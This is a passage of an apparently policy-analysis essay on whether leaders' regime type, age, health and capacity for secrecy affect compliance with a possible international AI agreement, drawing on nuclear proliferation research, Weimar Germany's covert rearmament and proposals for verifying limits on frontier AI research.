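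Fuhrmann and Horowitz's result held when they also accounted for Way and Weeks's explanation, personalist rule. Having been a rebel multiplied the odds that a leader pursued nuclear weapons by about seven. Leading a personalist regime multiplied them by about three, but that estimate was only weakly significant. Former rebels also led democracies, so rebel experience was not simply a proxy for dictatorship.

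Fuhrmann and Horowitz define rebels very broadly. Their definition covers more than a third of the years in the data and includes Jawaharlal Nehru, who resisted British rule without violence, and Charles de Gaulle, who fought the German occupation in uniform. The results hold without de Gaulle or other French leaders. But countries that have suffered occupation or civil war produce many rebels and also have particular reasons to want nuclear weapons, which could explain the results. Fuhrmann and Horowitz controlled for civil war and compared leaders of the same country, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

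If they are right, a negotiating partner should look at more than audience costs. Neither Xi nor Trump is a former rebel. A successor's attitude to risk could differ even if the political system stayed the same.

### Pursuing a weapon, signing a treaty and violating one

A government that pursues a weapon may never have promised not to. India and Israel never joined the NPT, and France tested its first bomb eight years before the treaty opened for signature. None of them violated it, but Fuhrmann and Horowitz classify all three as pursuers in their data.

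Comparing their list of 16 countries with the dates on which countries joined the NPT shows that five pursued the bomb while bound by the treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Yugoslavia. (South Korea joined in April 1975, and the list counts 1975 as the last year of its programme.) None of the five was a democracy. But Way and Weeks do not classify Iran as personalist, and Yugoslavia had a collective presidency with a rotating chairman at the time, so personalism can't explain every case.

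Five countries are too few to estimate the effect of regime type on violation. The pattern could also arise from differences in which governments join treaties. Suppose there are 100 democracies and 100 boss-led regimes, and ten governments in each group pursue nuclear weapons. Eight of those ten democracies stay out of the treaty, while eight of the ten boss-led regimes join and cheat. All the governments that don't pursue weapons join and comply. Both groups then pursue weapons at the same rate, but about 2% of the democracies in the treaty are violating it, compared with 8% of the boss-led regimes.

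Empirical data give this account some support. Way and Weeks mention research by Nicholas Miller and Scott Sagan, who found that democracies' commitments to non-proliferation are more durable once they have joined the NPT. Chyzh's finding that bosses sign more and comply less also supports it. It remains unclear how much of the difference comes from voters holding leaders to their promises and how much from democracies declining to make promises they would not keep.

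*Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, by Schmid, Tallberg and Koliev, describes a planned survey experiment that may eventually help answer this question. It would ask about 2,000 senior officials in ten countries, some democratic and some autocratic, about hypothetical treaties that vary in their subject, the values they promote, how they are enforced and whether other democracies and autocracies comply. The researchers expect officials in democracies to favour compliance more, especially with agreements on social and political reform. They expect a smaller gap for technical agreements, and for those that respect states' autonomy or that most other autocracies already keep.

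These are only expectations. Schmid's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) listed the study in January as work in progress, with a pre-analysis plan available on request but no paper. Even strong results would only show what officials prefer, and a head of government who decides on a covert programme might never ask those officials.

### Would AI limits bind only the United States?

Respect for law, as well as pressure from voters, may improve compliance in democracies. In a review of research on compliance, Simmons notes that arguments about regime type often rest on the idea that liberal states carry their respect for law into their dealings abroad. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) apply a version of this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, written in July for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that the rule of law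 would make Americans more or less obey an AI agreement, while the Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China did. In their view, China wants AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat.

Dodge and Hochberg cite no source on American treaty law, which is more complicated than they suggest. The US Constitution makes treaties part of the law of the land, but in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that courts can't enforce some treaties until Congress passes a law implementing them. Congress passed such a law for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998. If it did the same for an AI agreement, prosecutors could take a company to court for training a model above the agreement's limit. Private companies build the most advanced American AI, so Dodge and Hochberg have a good case on this point.

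Courts would be much less use against a president who ordered a covert programme. To sue, someone would have to know about the programme, show that it had harmed them personally and overcome the government's power to withhold state secrets. Judges are also reluctant to rule on foreign policy. In 1979 Senator Barry Goldwater challenged President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether Carter had acted lawfully. Democratic governments also do not always act as one body. Carcelli, who studied a 2001 agreement among wealthy countries on foreign aid, argues that having several separate bureaucracies can weaken compliance by shielding some officials from pressure to comply.

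The Chinese government doesn't need independent courts to make companies obey. Governments can often restrain a company with a letter. Dodge and Hochberg describe how a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public release in June 2026. If the Chinese leadership wanted to keep an agreement, it could probably enforce it at home at least as quickly. Dodge and Hochberg's argument therefore depends on the claim that the leadership would not want to keep it, and the rule of law does little to establish that claim.

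Dodge and Hochberg compare China to Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and to the Soviet Union under Cold War arms control. Germany began to rearm in secret in the 1920s, under the elected governments of the Weimar Republic, so its case doesn't show that democracy prevents cheating. Dodge and Hochberg also say that the other powers knew of Germany's violations and lacked the will to respond, which would have encouraged any kind of government to cheat. The Soviet Union is a better example. It ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining the treaty that banned such weapons, while the United States had given up its own programme.

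The strongest reply is that an agreement can work without equal enforcement at home if each side can detect the other's violations and respond in time. The Soviet biological weapons programme broke a treaty that had no inspections. Dodge and Hochberg answer that inspectors could never verify limits on AI, because the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign. That is a serious objection to rules about how governments use AI, but a weaker one to the limits in the MIRI draft, which apply to chips and training runs whatever their purpose. But if inspectors could not find hidden chips in China, the agreement would restrain the United States more, because American companies would still face whistleblowers, journalists and prosecutors.

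## Age, mortality and legacy

A leader who dies soon after breaking an agreement escapes the later penalties, and the leaders who would have to keep an AI agreement are old. Trump turned 80 in June 2026, Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, is 74, and Xi is 73. They may have little reason to fear sanctions in the 2040s, but age is also associated with other factors, not all of which make cheating more attractive.

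### What age can stand for

An older leader may differ from a younger one in at least four ways:

- Fewer years to live. This matters most for penalties that leaders have to be alive to feel, such as prison.
- Fewer years in office. The exit hazard includes death, so it tends to rise with age, but a young president in a final term may have less time left than an old dictator.
- More experience. Someone who has lived through sanctions and inspections may have a better idea of what a violation leads to, and also of how to hide one.
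- Worse health or judgement. Estimates in *Human Capital and Administrative Burden* put mild cognitive impairment at 10–20% of people aged 65 and over, with the fastest decline after 80. But these rates tell us nothing about any particular leader, and *Cognitive Screening of Federal Public Leaders* notes that research has hardly documented the cognitive health of people in public office.

Most leaders leave office long before they die. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, compiled the ages at which leaders around the world left office and died. In the most democratic countries, leaders left office at an average age of 59 and lived for another 18 years. In the least democratic, they left at 56 and lived for another 11. Only 3% of leaders in the most democratic countries died in office, compared with 13% in the least democratic. Leaders as old as 80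 are unusual, and the typical leader will therefore have lost office but still be alive if a penalty arrives ten years after a violation.

Impatience (δ) is not on the list because it seems to have little to do with age. In *Aging and Economic Preferences*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2023) combined experiments in which people chose between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. Across about 115,000 participants, older people were very slightly more patient, with a correlation of 0.04, which means age explained less than 0.2% of the variation. Willingness to take risks was similarly unrelated to age for practical purposes. In *Older Age Is Associated with Temporal Discounting of Time Use*, Shavit, Anderson and Carstensen (2023) also note that there is no evidence that older people discount money differently, despite having less time ahead of them. The participants weren't heads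 of government, but there seems to be no good reason to assume a higher δ for an older leader. Age should enter the calculation through the exit hazard, if at all.

The effects of a leader's age, experience and remaining years of life are hard to separate because all three change with each year in power. Researchers can compare a 75-year-old newcomer with a 75-year-old who has ruled for two decades, but the two probably differ in many other ways.

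### Why a short life need not mean a short horizon

The weight a leader places on life after office, φ, also applies to outcomes after the leader's death, so a leader who expects to die soon can still care a great deal about the distant future.

Suppose two leaders both have an impatience of 2%. The older one has an exit hazard of 20%, so he expects about five more years in office, but he cares a lot about how people will remember him (φ = 0.9). The younger one has an exit hazard of 5% and expects twenty more years, but cares little about what happens after leaving office (φ = 0.1). An outcome 20 years away keeps 60% of its weight for the older leader and 29% for the younger one.

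A high φ does not determine whether a leader will comply, because leaders may want to be remembered for a lasting peace or for a final triumph over a rival. For example, a leader who cares only about reputation might value the credit for a lasting AI agreement at 50. Suppose cheating has a 50% chance of producing a decisive lead, which would bring credit worth 120, and a 50% chance of exposure, which would bring blame worth 60. Cheating is then worth 30 on average, so the leader complies. A leader who counts the credit but ignores the blame would value cheating at 60 and violate the agreement.

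Evidence from economic policy suggests that φ is well below 1 for many dictators. Jong-A-Pin and Mierau's (2022) *No country for old men* models a dictator who spreads a country's resources over his expected reign. If the risk of death or overthrow rises, he uses them up faster and growth falls. Data on dictators in 116 countries support this, even with controls for fixed differences between dictators. A dictator who cared fully about the country he would leave behind should not behave this way. However, growth might also fall because investors expect a struggle over the succession.

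Elected politicians show a similar pattern, at least in local government. McClean compared Japanese towns that elected younger mayors with towns that elected older ones. Younger mayors spent more on child welfare, especially on long-term investments, while older mayors expanded short-term benefits for the elderly. But the difference may have less to do with time horizons than with politicians looking after people their own age.

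### Are older leaders more aggressive?

The two main studies of leaders' ages and international conflict reach opposite conclusions. In *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, Horowitz, McDermott and Stam (2005) examined more than 100,000 pairs of states between 1875 and 2002 and found that older leaders were generally more likely to start and escalate military disputes. This effect was largest in regimes between democracy and autocracy, but it also appeared in democracies. In personalist regimes, the relative risk of conflict fell as the leader aged.

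Two of the three researchers later extended this work in the book *Why Leaders Fight*, which covers more than 2,400 leaders. They again found that older leaders were willing to take greater risks, especially in democracies, as Serwer (2016) explains in his review, *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*.

In *Leader age and international conflict* (2024), Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager found that countries were much less likely to engage in military conflict when an older candidate had narrowly beaten a younger one. They argue that earlier comparisons could be misleading because leaders do not come to power at random. For example, voters who expect trouble abroad might prefer an older leader. Older leaders would then be in office during more conflicts without having caused them.

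In *The General Age of Leadership*, Spisak (2012) showed 145 volunteers pairs of computer-generated faces and asked which person they would choose as president. They preferred older faces for a country at war and younger ones for a country at peace. In a second experiment, Spisak blended the faces with Barack Obama's or John McCain's, and participants still preferred the older versions in wartime. The participants were mostly in their twenties and no real office was at stake, so it is unclear how much this preference affects actual elections.

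A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose half of all elections take place in dangerous times, when a country led by a younger person has a 30% chance of entering a dispute, and half in calm times, when the chance is 5%. Older leaders are more cautious, which lowers these chances by a fifth, to 24% and 4%. Voters choose the older candidate 70% of the time in dangerous times and 30% of the time in calm ones. Older leaders will then enter disputes 18% of the time and younger ones only 12.5% of the time, even though electing an older leader makes a dispute less likely in both kinds of times.

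Researchers can try to control for danger, but only for the kinds they can measure. Bertoli and colleagues instead used a method called regression discontinuity. It works roughly as follows:

1. Take elections between candidates of very different ages and arrange them by the older candidate's margin, from a heavy defeat to a landslide victory.
2. Set aside the lopsided results. A country where the older candidate wins by 20 points may well differ from one where he or she loses by 20, for instance because it faces a greater threat.
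3. Compare the countries on either side of zero. When a few votes decide the result, luck largely determines which candidate wins, so the two groups of countries should be similar on average.
4. If the amount of later conflict jumps at zero, attribute the jump to the winner.

In the made-up example, close elections would be equally common in dangerous and calm times for both groups. Younger winners would enter disputes 17.5% of the time and older winners 14% of the time, so the comparison would correctly show that older leaders are more cautious.

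This makes Bertoli and colleagues' result the better evidence on what happens when a democracy elects the older of two candidates. Horowitz and colleagues' result describes which leaders were in office when disputes began, which could help forecast conflict even if age itself doesn't cause it. Their result also covers autocracies, where the close-election method can't be used because no elections are genuinely close. But Horowitz and colleagues found that risk rises with age in democracies too, so the difference in coverage doesn't explain the disagreement on its own.

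Even the close-election result does not isolate age, because the older candidate usually has more experience and may more often come from a particular party or already hold the office. It also does not show what happens as an individual leader ages. Close elections between candidates of very different ages are fairly rare, and striking results from small samples can be flukes. *No, I don't believe that claim based on regression discontinuity analysis that* (2020), a blog post about another close-election study, rejects a statistically significant finding that winning narrowly makes American governors live five to ten years longer. The direction of Bertoli and colleagues' result is probably more reliable than its size.

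Both studies measured military conflict, not treaty violations. An older leader who wants to avoid confrontation might keep arms agreements, or might violate them through a secret programme.

### Making peace before it is too late

Research on civil wars deals more directly with agreements. In *Rebel Leader Age and the Outcomes of Civil Wars*, Silverman, Acosta and Huang (2023) argue that elderly rebel leaders are more willing to settle because they have little time left and want to leave a legacy, and because older people tend to be better at compromise. They tested this on 425 rebel leaders active between 1980 and 2011. Rebels led by someone aged 65 or over reached a peace agreement in 5.4% of the years observed, compared with 3.7% for leaders aged 36 to 64 and 1.6% for younger ones. The pattern remained after they accounted for how long the leader had been in charge and how long the war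 had lasted.

Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, survived a plane crash in the Libyan desert in April 1992. People close to him said it had reminded him of his mortality and made him readier to compromise. The following year, aged 64, he signed the first Oslo agreement with Israel. King Hussein of Jordan learned that he had cancer in 1992 and made peace with Israel in 1994. He later said he had felt he must do everything he could "in whatever time I had left".

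Arafat may have changed course for other reasons. He had lost Soviet support and had damaged his position by siding with Saddam Hussein in the Gulf War. The peace also did not last. Silverman and colleagues blame the violence that began in 2000 mainly on younger activists, but any concern Arafat had for his legacy did not prevent it. Their statistics show that older rebels sign more agreements, but not that they keep them.

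An ageing ruler can pursue a legacy without making peace. Engelsberg Ideas' *The rise of the gerontocrats* describes how the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev turned to glorifying himself in his last years and had books ghostwritten for him.

### Illness in office

Serious illness can shorten a leader's time in office even before it kills. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith point out that a dying leader can no longer promise supporters the lasting privileges that keep them loyal.

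Suppose an established dictator would certainly keep a given supporter, while a new ruler would have only a 10% chance of keeping him. If the dictator has a 95% chance of surviving the year, the supporter has a 95.5% chance of remaining in favour by staying loyal. If the dictator's chance of surviving falls to 40%, the supporter's chance falls to 46%. That makes a rival who offers a large reward much more attractive.

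The data fit this account fairly well. In the year a leader died of a chronic illness such as cancer, their risk of removal at home was nearly four times that of a healthy leader. For other natural deaths, which supporters were less likely to foresee, the risk was about two and a half times as high. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith used obituaries to establish what leaders died of, but could not establish who knew about the illness at the time.

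They also considered the more obvious explanation, that sick leaders lose power because they govern badly. If so, economic growth should fall as a chronically ill leader approaches death. Instead, growth rose by about two percentage points in the year of death, which they attribute to leaders spending more to keep their supporters. This is hard to reconcile with Jong-A-Pin and Mierau's finding about ageing dictators, although that study concerns shorter horizons among dictators, while this one concerns fatal illness in all kinds of regime. Growth is also a crude test of judgement, because a leader could manage the economy well and still badly misjudge the risk that inspectors will find a secret laboratory.

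A leader's secrecy about an illness may matter as much for arms agreements as the illness itself. Leaders have good reason to hide a disease if their supporters might desert them over it, so the other parties may think a leader has decades left when he has only a few years. French doctors began treating the Shah of Iran for lymphoma in 1974. He kept the disease secret while American officials negotiated with him over nuclear reactors, and he fell from power in 1979.

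### Waiting for an old ruler to die

Other people also adjust to a leader's age. Magni Berton and Panel (2014), in *Elderhood and compliance*, argue that opponents of a dictator are less likely to rebel when he is old because they can wait. They point to the papacy, which has no mechanism to dismiss an unpopular pope and where the cardinals have chosen men averaging 64 years old since 1503. In data on 149 countries between 1946 and 2001, civil war was less likely under older dictators, but only in regimes without a ruling party, military junta or royal family to manage the succession. A later version, *Alternation through Death* (2018), finds the same overall contrast between dictatorships and democracies in 160 countries.

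This seems to conflict with Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's estimate that being ten years older raises a leader's risk of removal in a coup or revolt by about 60%. Both could be right if ordinary opponents wait while insiders, who have privileges to protect, act before the leader dies. An old personalist ruler might then have less to fear from the public and more from his own officers.

Foreign governments that expect a violator to die soon may also decide that sanctions are not worth the trouble and wait, hoping for a better successor. That would weaken the threat that was supposed to deter him. Waiting would be especially risky with AI because the chance to respond might pass before the leader died. It can also take more than one death to change a policy. The Soviet leaders Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko all died in office between November 1982 and March 1985.

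Foreign officials judge an old leader by more than chronological age. In *More than a Number*, Byun and Carson (2023) used declassified documents to study how American officials saw three elderly leaders during the Cold War: Syngman Rhee of South Korea, and Mao Zedong and Zhou Enlai of China. Face-to-face meetings strongly influenced the officials' views. A leader who seemed senile in person activated negative stereotypes about old age, but one whom officials had long thought senile could surprise them by being alert. These impressions affected whether Washington dealt with the leader directly or tried to bypass him. A government that bypasses an old leader may reach an understanding with officials who can't carry it out, or who will be out of favour once he dies.

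### What Trump, Xi and Putin say about their legacies

Trump will be 82 when his term ends. In his 2025 inaugural address, he said his proudest legacy would be "that of a peacemaker and unifier". That August he told Fox News he wanted to end the war in Ukraine partly to improve his chances of getting to heaven. That motive would give him a reason to care about what happens after he leaves office and after he dies. But he has also said he wants to preserve the American lead in AI, and a leader could want to be remembered for either a treaty or a decisive lead.

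Xi's stated goals reach far beyond his likely time in power. He has promised the "great rejuvenation" of the Chinese nation by mid-century, and he would be 96 at the centenary of the People's Republic in 2049. He has sounded more urgent on Taiwan, saying in 2013 that the two sides could not keep passing their political differences from generation to generation.

Changes to Russia's constitution in 2020 allow Putin to stay in office until 2036, when he would be 83. In June 2022, a few months after invading Ukraine, he compared himself to Peter the Great and suggested that his own generation also had to take back Russian land.

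Public statements like these are weak evidence of what a leader would do in secret, since leaders tailor them to an audience. Xi and Putin spoke less guardedly in September 2025, when a microphone in Beijing picked them up discussing organ transplants and whether people might live to 150 this century. It may only have been small talk, but an old leader who believed such lifespans were possible would have a longer time horizon than his age suggests.

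## How well different regimes can hide a covert programme

A leader of any age can delay the penalty for a violation by keeping the violation secret for longer, and an old leader may die before the penalty arrives. A regime's capacity to conceal is how long it can run a covert programme before the other parties have convincing evidence of it. Suspicion alone isn't enough, because governments find it hard to agree on sanctions while the accused can plausibly deny the violation.

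Suppose that discovery is equally likely in every year, takes *S* years on average and brings the penalty at once. A leader with a combined discount rate of *r* then gives the penalty this share of its full weight:

1 / (1 + *r* × *S*).

| Average time to discovery | Patient leader (5%) | Impatient leader (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 91% | 67% |
| 5 years | 80% | 44% |
| 10 years | 67% | 29% |

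Cutting the time to discovery from ten years to two more than doubles the penalty's weight for the impatient leader but adds only about a third for the patient one. Even so, slightly more secrecy can change the patient leader's decision. In the earlier example of a fast programme, the patient leader complied because a penalty of 130 at year 6 outweighed a gain of 100 at year 2. If the government could hide the programme for two more years, the penalty would be worth 87.1 today and the gain 90.5, so the leader would cheat.

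### What gives a programme away

A covert programme needs money, buildings and people. In an open state, members of parliament can question ministers about it, auditors can ask where the money went, courts can order officials to hand over documents, and an unhappy employee can call a newspaper. In a closed state these channels are weak or missing, so the other parties to the agreement depend mostly on defectors and their own intelligence services.

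Much of the useful evidence in an open state is in routine documents. Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, describe how foreign officers tracked German rearmament after the First World War. An Allied committee under the French marshal Ferdinand Foch read German newspapers and manufacturers' catalogues, and found a German firm openly advertising military aircraft. The British noticed that the defence ministry's telephone directory listed a general staff, which Germany had promised to abolish, and found subsidies to arms manufacturers in the budget. A government that publishes no honest budget and controls its newspapers denies its rivals most of this evidence.

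### Do closed regimes keep secrets better?

Some well-known cases suggest that autocracies are better at hiding covert programmes. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme for well over a decade, until a senior scientist defected. Coe and Vaynman note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that outsiders discovered parts of Iraq's weapons programmes only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. The known cases may also understate the advantage, because they exclude any programme that was never discovered.

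But defectors revealed both of those secrets, and closed regimes give people strong reasons to defect. An official who fears a purge may want to leave anyway, and knowing about a secret weapon makes another country more likely to take them in.

Fear also distorts reporting inside the regime, because subordinates who expect punishment for bad news will exaggerate the programme's progress and play down its leaks. This can make the leader overconfident about how well hidden the programme is, even if it is no easier to find. The leader may then start a programme that they would have rejected if the reports had been accurate.

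Democracies can also keep very large programmes secret. The American project to build the first atomic bomb employed more than 100,000 people, and most members of Congress knew nothing about it. Britain spent about £1 billion on upgrading its Polaris nuclear missiles, largely during the 1970s, before the defence secretary told Parliament in 1980. Neither project violated an arms agreement, but they show that elections and a free press do not rule out concealment. However, a violator mainly needs to deceive foreign governments, and hiding a programme from voters may not achieve that. Soviet spies, for example, were working inside the atomic bomb project.

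Germany allows a rough comparison within one country, because it was a democracy until 1933 and a dictatorship afterwards. In October 1933, nine months after Hitler took power, the French general staff estimated the German army at about 140,000 men, a figure Burns and Urquidi consider quite accurate in light of later evidence. The next month a French politician with no official sources described German violations in such detail that the British military attaché assumed he had them. However, the new regime had had little time to close off the country, and a growing army is much harder to hide than a laboratory.

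Closed regimes probably do have an advantage, then, but these cases don't show how large it is.

### A democracy in violation

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to an army of 100,000 and banned it from producing aircraft, tanks, heavy artillery, submarines and chemical weapons. Allied inspectors worked inside Germany to enforce these terms. The German army, the Reichswehr, therefore moved some of the forbidden work to the Soviet Union.

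Johnson's *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration* describes Germany's secret military cooperation with the Soviet Union. The Reichswehr set up a secret liaison office in 1921, and in 1922 it began investing in an aircraft plant near Moscow and chemical weapons factories near Samara. In 1925 it leased an airbase at Lipetsk, where German pilots trained and manufacturers tested new designs. Joint work on poison gas and a school for tank crews followed. In return, the Soviets got access to German technology and training for their officers.

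Civilians shared responsibility with the army for these violations. General Hans von Seeckt, the army's commander until 1926, wrote in 1922 that the government must not have even official knowledge of the negotiations with the Soviets. But according to a study that Burns and Urquidi cite, leading members of every cabinet in the 1920s knew at least roughly what was going on, and some actively helped. *The Consensus on Defense and Weimar Prussia's Civil Service* (Bergien 2008) argues that historians who treated the army as a "state within the state" overlooked how widely civilians and local officials supported the illegal preparations.

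On 3 December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* revealed that ships were carrying munitions from Russia to the Reichswehr. The Social Democrats' newspaper published its own story six days later. The party had also heard from dock workers in Stettin, who had seen the shells arrive and admitted taking extra money to keep quiet, according to a history excerpted on the blog Far Outliers (2024).

Philipp Scheidemann, a leading Social Democrat and former head of government, took the story to the Reichstag, the German parliament, on 16 December, where parliamentary immunity protected him from prosecution. *Secret Arming*, a newspaper report from that week, describes how he named four ships that had brought shells from Leningrad and said that officers had travelled to Russia on false passports, and how nationalist members shouted "traitor" and walked out. The chancellor, Wilhelm Marx, declined to answer,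 and the next day the Reichstag voted his government out of office.

Witnesses talked, newspapers printed their accounts, and a politician used his immunity to repeat them. The German government fell within a day, about five years after the first arrangements with the Soviets. *German Political Crisis*, a report of 20 December, said it was generally recognised that secret arming "must in future fail".

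Johnson writes that German cooperation with the Soviets resumed after a short pause and another round of revelations in early 1928, and then expanded. Gustav Stresemann, the foreign minister, approved this. He had received the Nobel Peace Prize six days before Scheidemann's speech. By 1931 hundreds of people were working at the three main bases.

### Why exposure did not restore compliance

The accusation of secret rearmament may not have been the main reason the government fell. According to Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *December 1926*, the Social Democrats had tolerated Marx's minority government until a speech by the leader of one of its parties convinced them that this cooperation was over. The nationalists, the party most hostile to disarmament, voted with the Social Democrats because they wanted seats in the next government. Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *January 1927* records that the nationalists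 got those seats that month, with Marx still chancellor.

German voters also had little wish to see the treaty kept. Most Germans thought Versailles harsh and unjust, as German History in Documents and Images' *Philipp Scheidemann Opposes the Acceptance of the Treaty of Versailles* explains. Scheidemann had argued against accepting it in 1919, and his speech turned moderate parties, as well as the nationalists, against the Social Democrats. Elz's *Foreign policy* describes revision of the treaty as the constant aim of German diplomacy between 1919 and 1933.

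The Allies gave Germans no reason to reconsider. On 24 November 1926 the British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told the House of Commons that "a certain number" of points of German disarmament were still outstanding (Hansard, 1926). On 11 December, eight days after the *Guardian* story, the Allies announced that their inspectors would leave at the end of January. They kept to that date despite Scheidemann's speech. On 5 February The Spectator (1927) reported that Germany had formally met its obligations.

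Citizens in McGillivray and Smith's model replace a leader who cheats to win back other countries' cooperation. But the Allies never stopped cooperating, so Germans had nothing to gain by replacing their government. Better inspections would not have solved this problem, because the Allies already had evidence of most of the violations and disagreed about what to do with it. Burns and Urquidi conclude that ordinary intelligence work uncovered German violations about as well as the inspectors did, and that both were remarkably effective, although German work in the Soviet Union was an important exception until 1926.

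The courts, meanwhile, punished people who exposed the violations. In March 1929 the weekly *Die Weltbühne* published an article suggesting that the army was secretly building an air force. Prosecutors charged its author, Walter Kreiser, and the magazine's editor, Carl von Ossietzky, with betraying military secrets. The prosecution was awkward for the government because it amounted to admitting that the article was true, and the foreign ministry's resistance helped delay the trial until November 1931. The court tried both men in closed session and sentenced them to 18 months in prison. It held that citizens owed loyalty to their country and could not denounce its treaty violations on their own initiative, even though those violations also broke German law, which included the treaty's military limits at the time.

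Openness may still have kept the violations small. Burns and Urquidi cite research by the historian Berenice Carroll, who found that German rearmament did not speed up significantly after the inspectors left. She attributes this partly to the many Germans who supported disarmament on moral or political grounds, and to industrialists who thought illegal work too risky. Governments also worried about damaging their foreign policy, and the depression after 1929 left less money for weapons. In 1931 the army had ten working tanks and 70 aircraft. In March 1933 it still had only enough ammunition for two weeks of war with Poland.

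Johnson gives the secret work much more weight because he looks at what Germany learned from it. By the early 1930s the army had dozens of aircraft prototypes, new tank designs and a generation of officers trained to use them, which allowed Hitler to expand the army quickly. Both accounts can be right, because someone counting tanks and aircraft in 1931 would have thought the violation fairly harmless, while the knowledge that mattered most for the next war was much harder to measure. The same could be true of an AI programme whose main product is better algorithms.

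Weimar Germany is an extreme case in one respect, because the victors of a war had imposed the treaty on it. Voters might feel more bound by an AI agreement that their own government had negotiated, but they could come to resent it too if they believed it was keeping their country behind a rival.

### When inspections are dangerous for the inspected

A government with nothing to hide may still refuse inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring good enough to prove compliance can also reveal weaknesses that another state could exploit. An agreement has to allow enough monitoring to prove compliance without exposing those weaknesses, and they think the conflict between these requirements is the main reason arms control is so rare.

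In their model, one state might arm in secret and another watches for signs of it. In slightly simplified form, the first state complies if

*d* × [*q* + *m*(1 − *q*)] × *B* ≥ *d* × *q* × *G* − *k*.

Here *q* is the chance that one period of covert work produces the weapon, *m* is the chance that monitoring detects the work if no weapon results, and *k* is what the work costs. *G* is the advantage the weapon would bring, *B* is the part of the agreement's benefit that the other state can withdraw, and *d* is the weight of the next period, as before. The left side is what the violator expects to lose, either because monitoring detects the work or because the finished weapon reveals the violation. The right side is the expected gain minus the cost.

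Suppose *d* is 0.95, *q* is 10%, *B* is 10 and *k* is 1. Monitoring must then have at least a 44% chance of detecting the work in each period if the weapon is worth 60, and at least an 88% chance if the weapon is worth 100.

Inspections can also reveal too much. Above some limit, the inspecting state would learn so much that it would rather attack, or arm itself, than keep the agreement. This limit would disappear if inspections revealed only whether the other state was complying. Coe and Vaynman show that some agreement would then always be possible, however tempting the violation.

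Closed regimes can probably accept less monitoring than open ones without putting their security at risk. In a country with a free press, where civilian firms own the relevant sites, inspectors would learn little that isn't already public. In a country where the military runs those sites and the government controls the news, they might learn about corruption, discontent among officers or how the leader protects himself. Suppose the open state can safely accept monitoring with up to a 90% chance of detection, and the closed state only up to 50%. Deterring cheating requires a higher chance of detection when the weapon is more valuable, so both states might be able to make an agreement on a weapon worth 60 units, but only the open state on one worth 100. A technology as valuable as advanced AI might therefore require more monitoring than a closed regime can safely accept, even if it has no intention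 of cheating.

Democracies have also resisted inspections that could expose military secrets. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces because they would have revealed how weak its defences were, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to protect it. Limits on large warships were easier to agree because spies could see a battleship under construction, which made inspectors unnecessary. During the negotiations that led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" and later decided that it could not accept its own proposal. The eventual solution for missile factories included a sensor that could show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

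If closed regimes have more innocent reasons to refuse inspections, their refusals are weaker evidence of cheating. Suppose that 20% of both open and closed governments are cheating, and that all the cheats refuse inspections. Honest governments refuse 10% of the time if they are open and 50% of the time if they are closed. There is then a 71% chance that an open government that refuses is cheating, compared with 33% for a closed one. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials mistook Saddam's obstruction before the 2003 invasion of Iraq for a sign of hidden weapons, when he mainly feared that the inspections would help the United States overthrow him.

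This complicates the proposal by Baker and colleagues that parties to an AI agreement could presume a violation from a refusal. Applied equally to everyone, the rule would lead to more false accusations against closed regimes than open ones. But exempting closed regimes would give any that wanted to cheat an obvious excuse.

### People as sensors in an AI agreement

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check that nobody is doing forbidden AI research. Monitoring hardware may reveal little at the research stage. By one estimate Scher cites, researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most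 effective ways to find a covert project.

Scher proposes anonymous channels for whistleblowers, financial rewards, and asylum that extends to their families. He models the rewards on a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. That programme relies on courts that protect informants from retaliation by their employers. A Chinese researcher who reported a state project to a foreign body would need protection from the state itself, and asylum only helps someone who can leave the country with their family. The *Weltbühne* trial suggests that democracies need safeguards too. An agreement could require every party to exempt reports to the inspectors from its secrecy laws, although a government already cheating might ignore that clause as well.

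Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows them to do with staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct. This seems sensible where researchers can safely contradict officials, but elsewhere it could make the interview useless, since a researcher is unlikely to reveal a state secret in front of officials. Interviews abroad would be more informative, but a closed regime would have reason to fear that foreign intelligence services would use them to recruit researchers.

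Scher suggests something similar to the missile sensor for companies and laboratories that submit to monitoring. An AI system could read all of an organisation's code and report to inspectors only whether it contains forbidden research. This could ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off for both kinds of regime, if inspectors could be sure that the system had read all the code and that nobody had tampered with it. It would not help inspectors find undeclared projects.

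How much regime type affects whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret. Suppose each of them has a 0.1% chance of informing in any year in an open state, and a 0.01% chance in a closed one, where the risks are greater. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody informs for three years is:

| People who know | Open state | Closed state |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 74% |
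| 50 | 86% | 99% |

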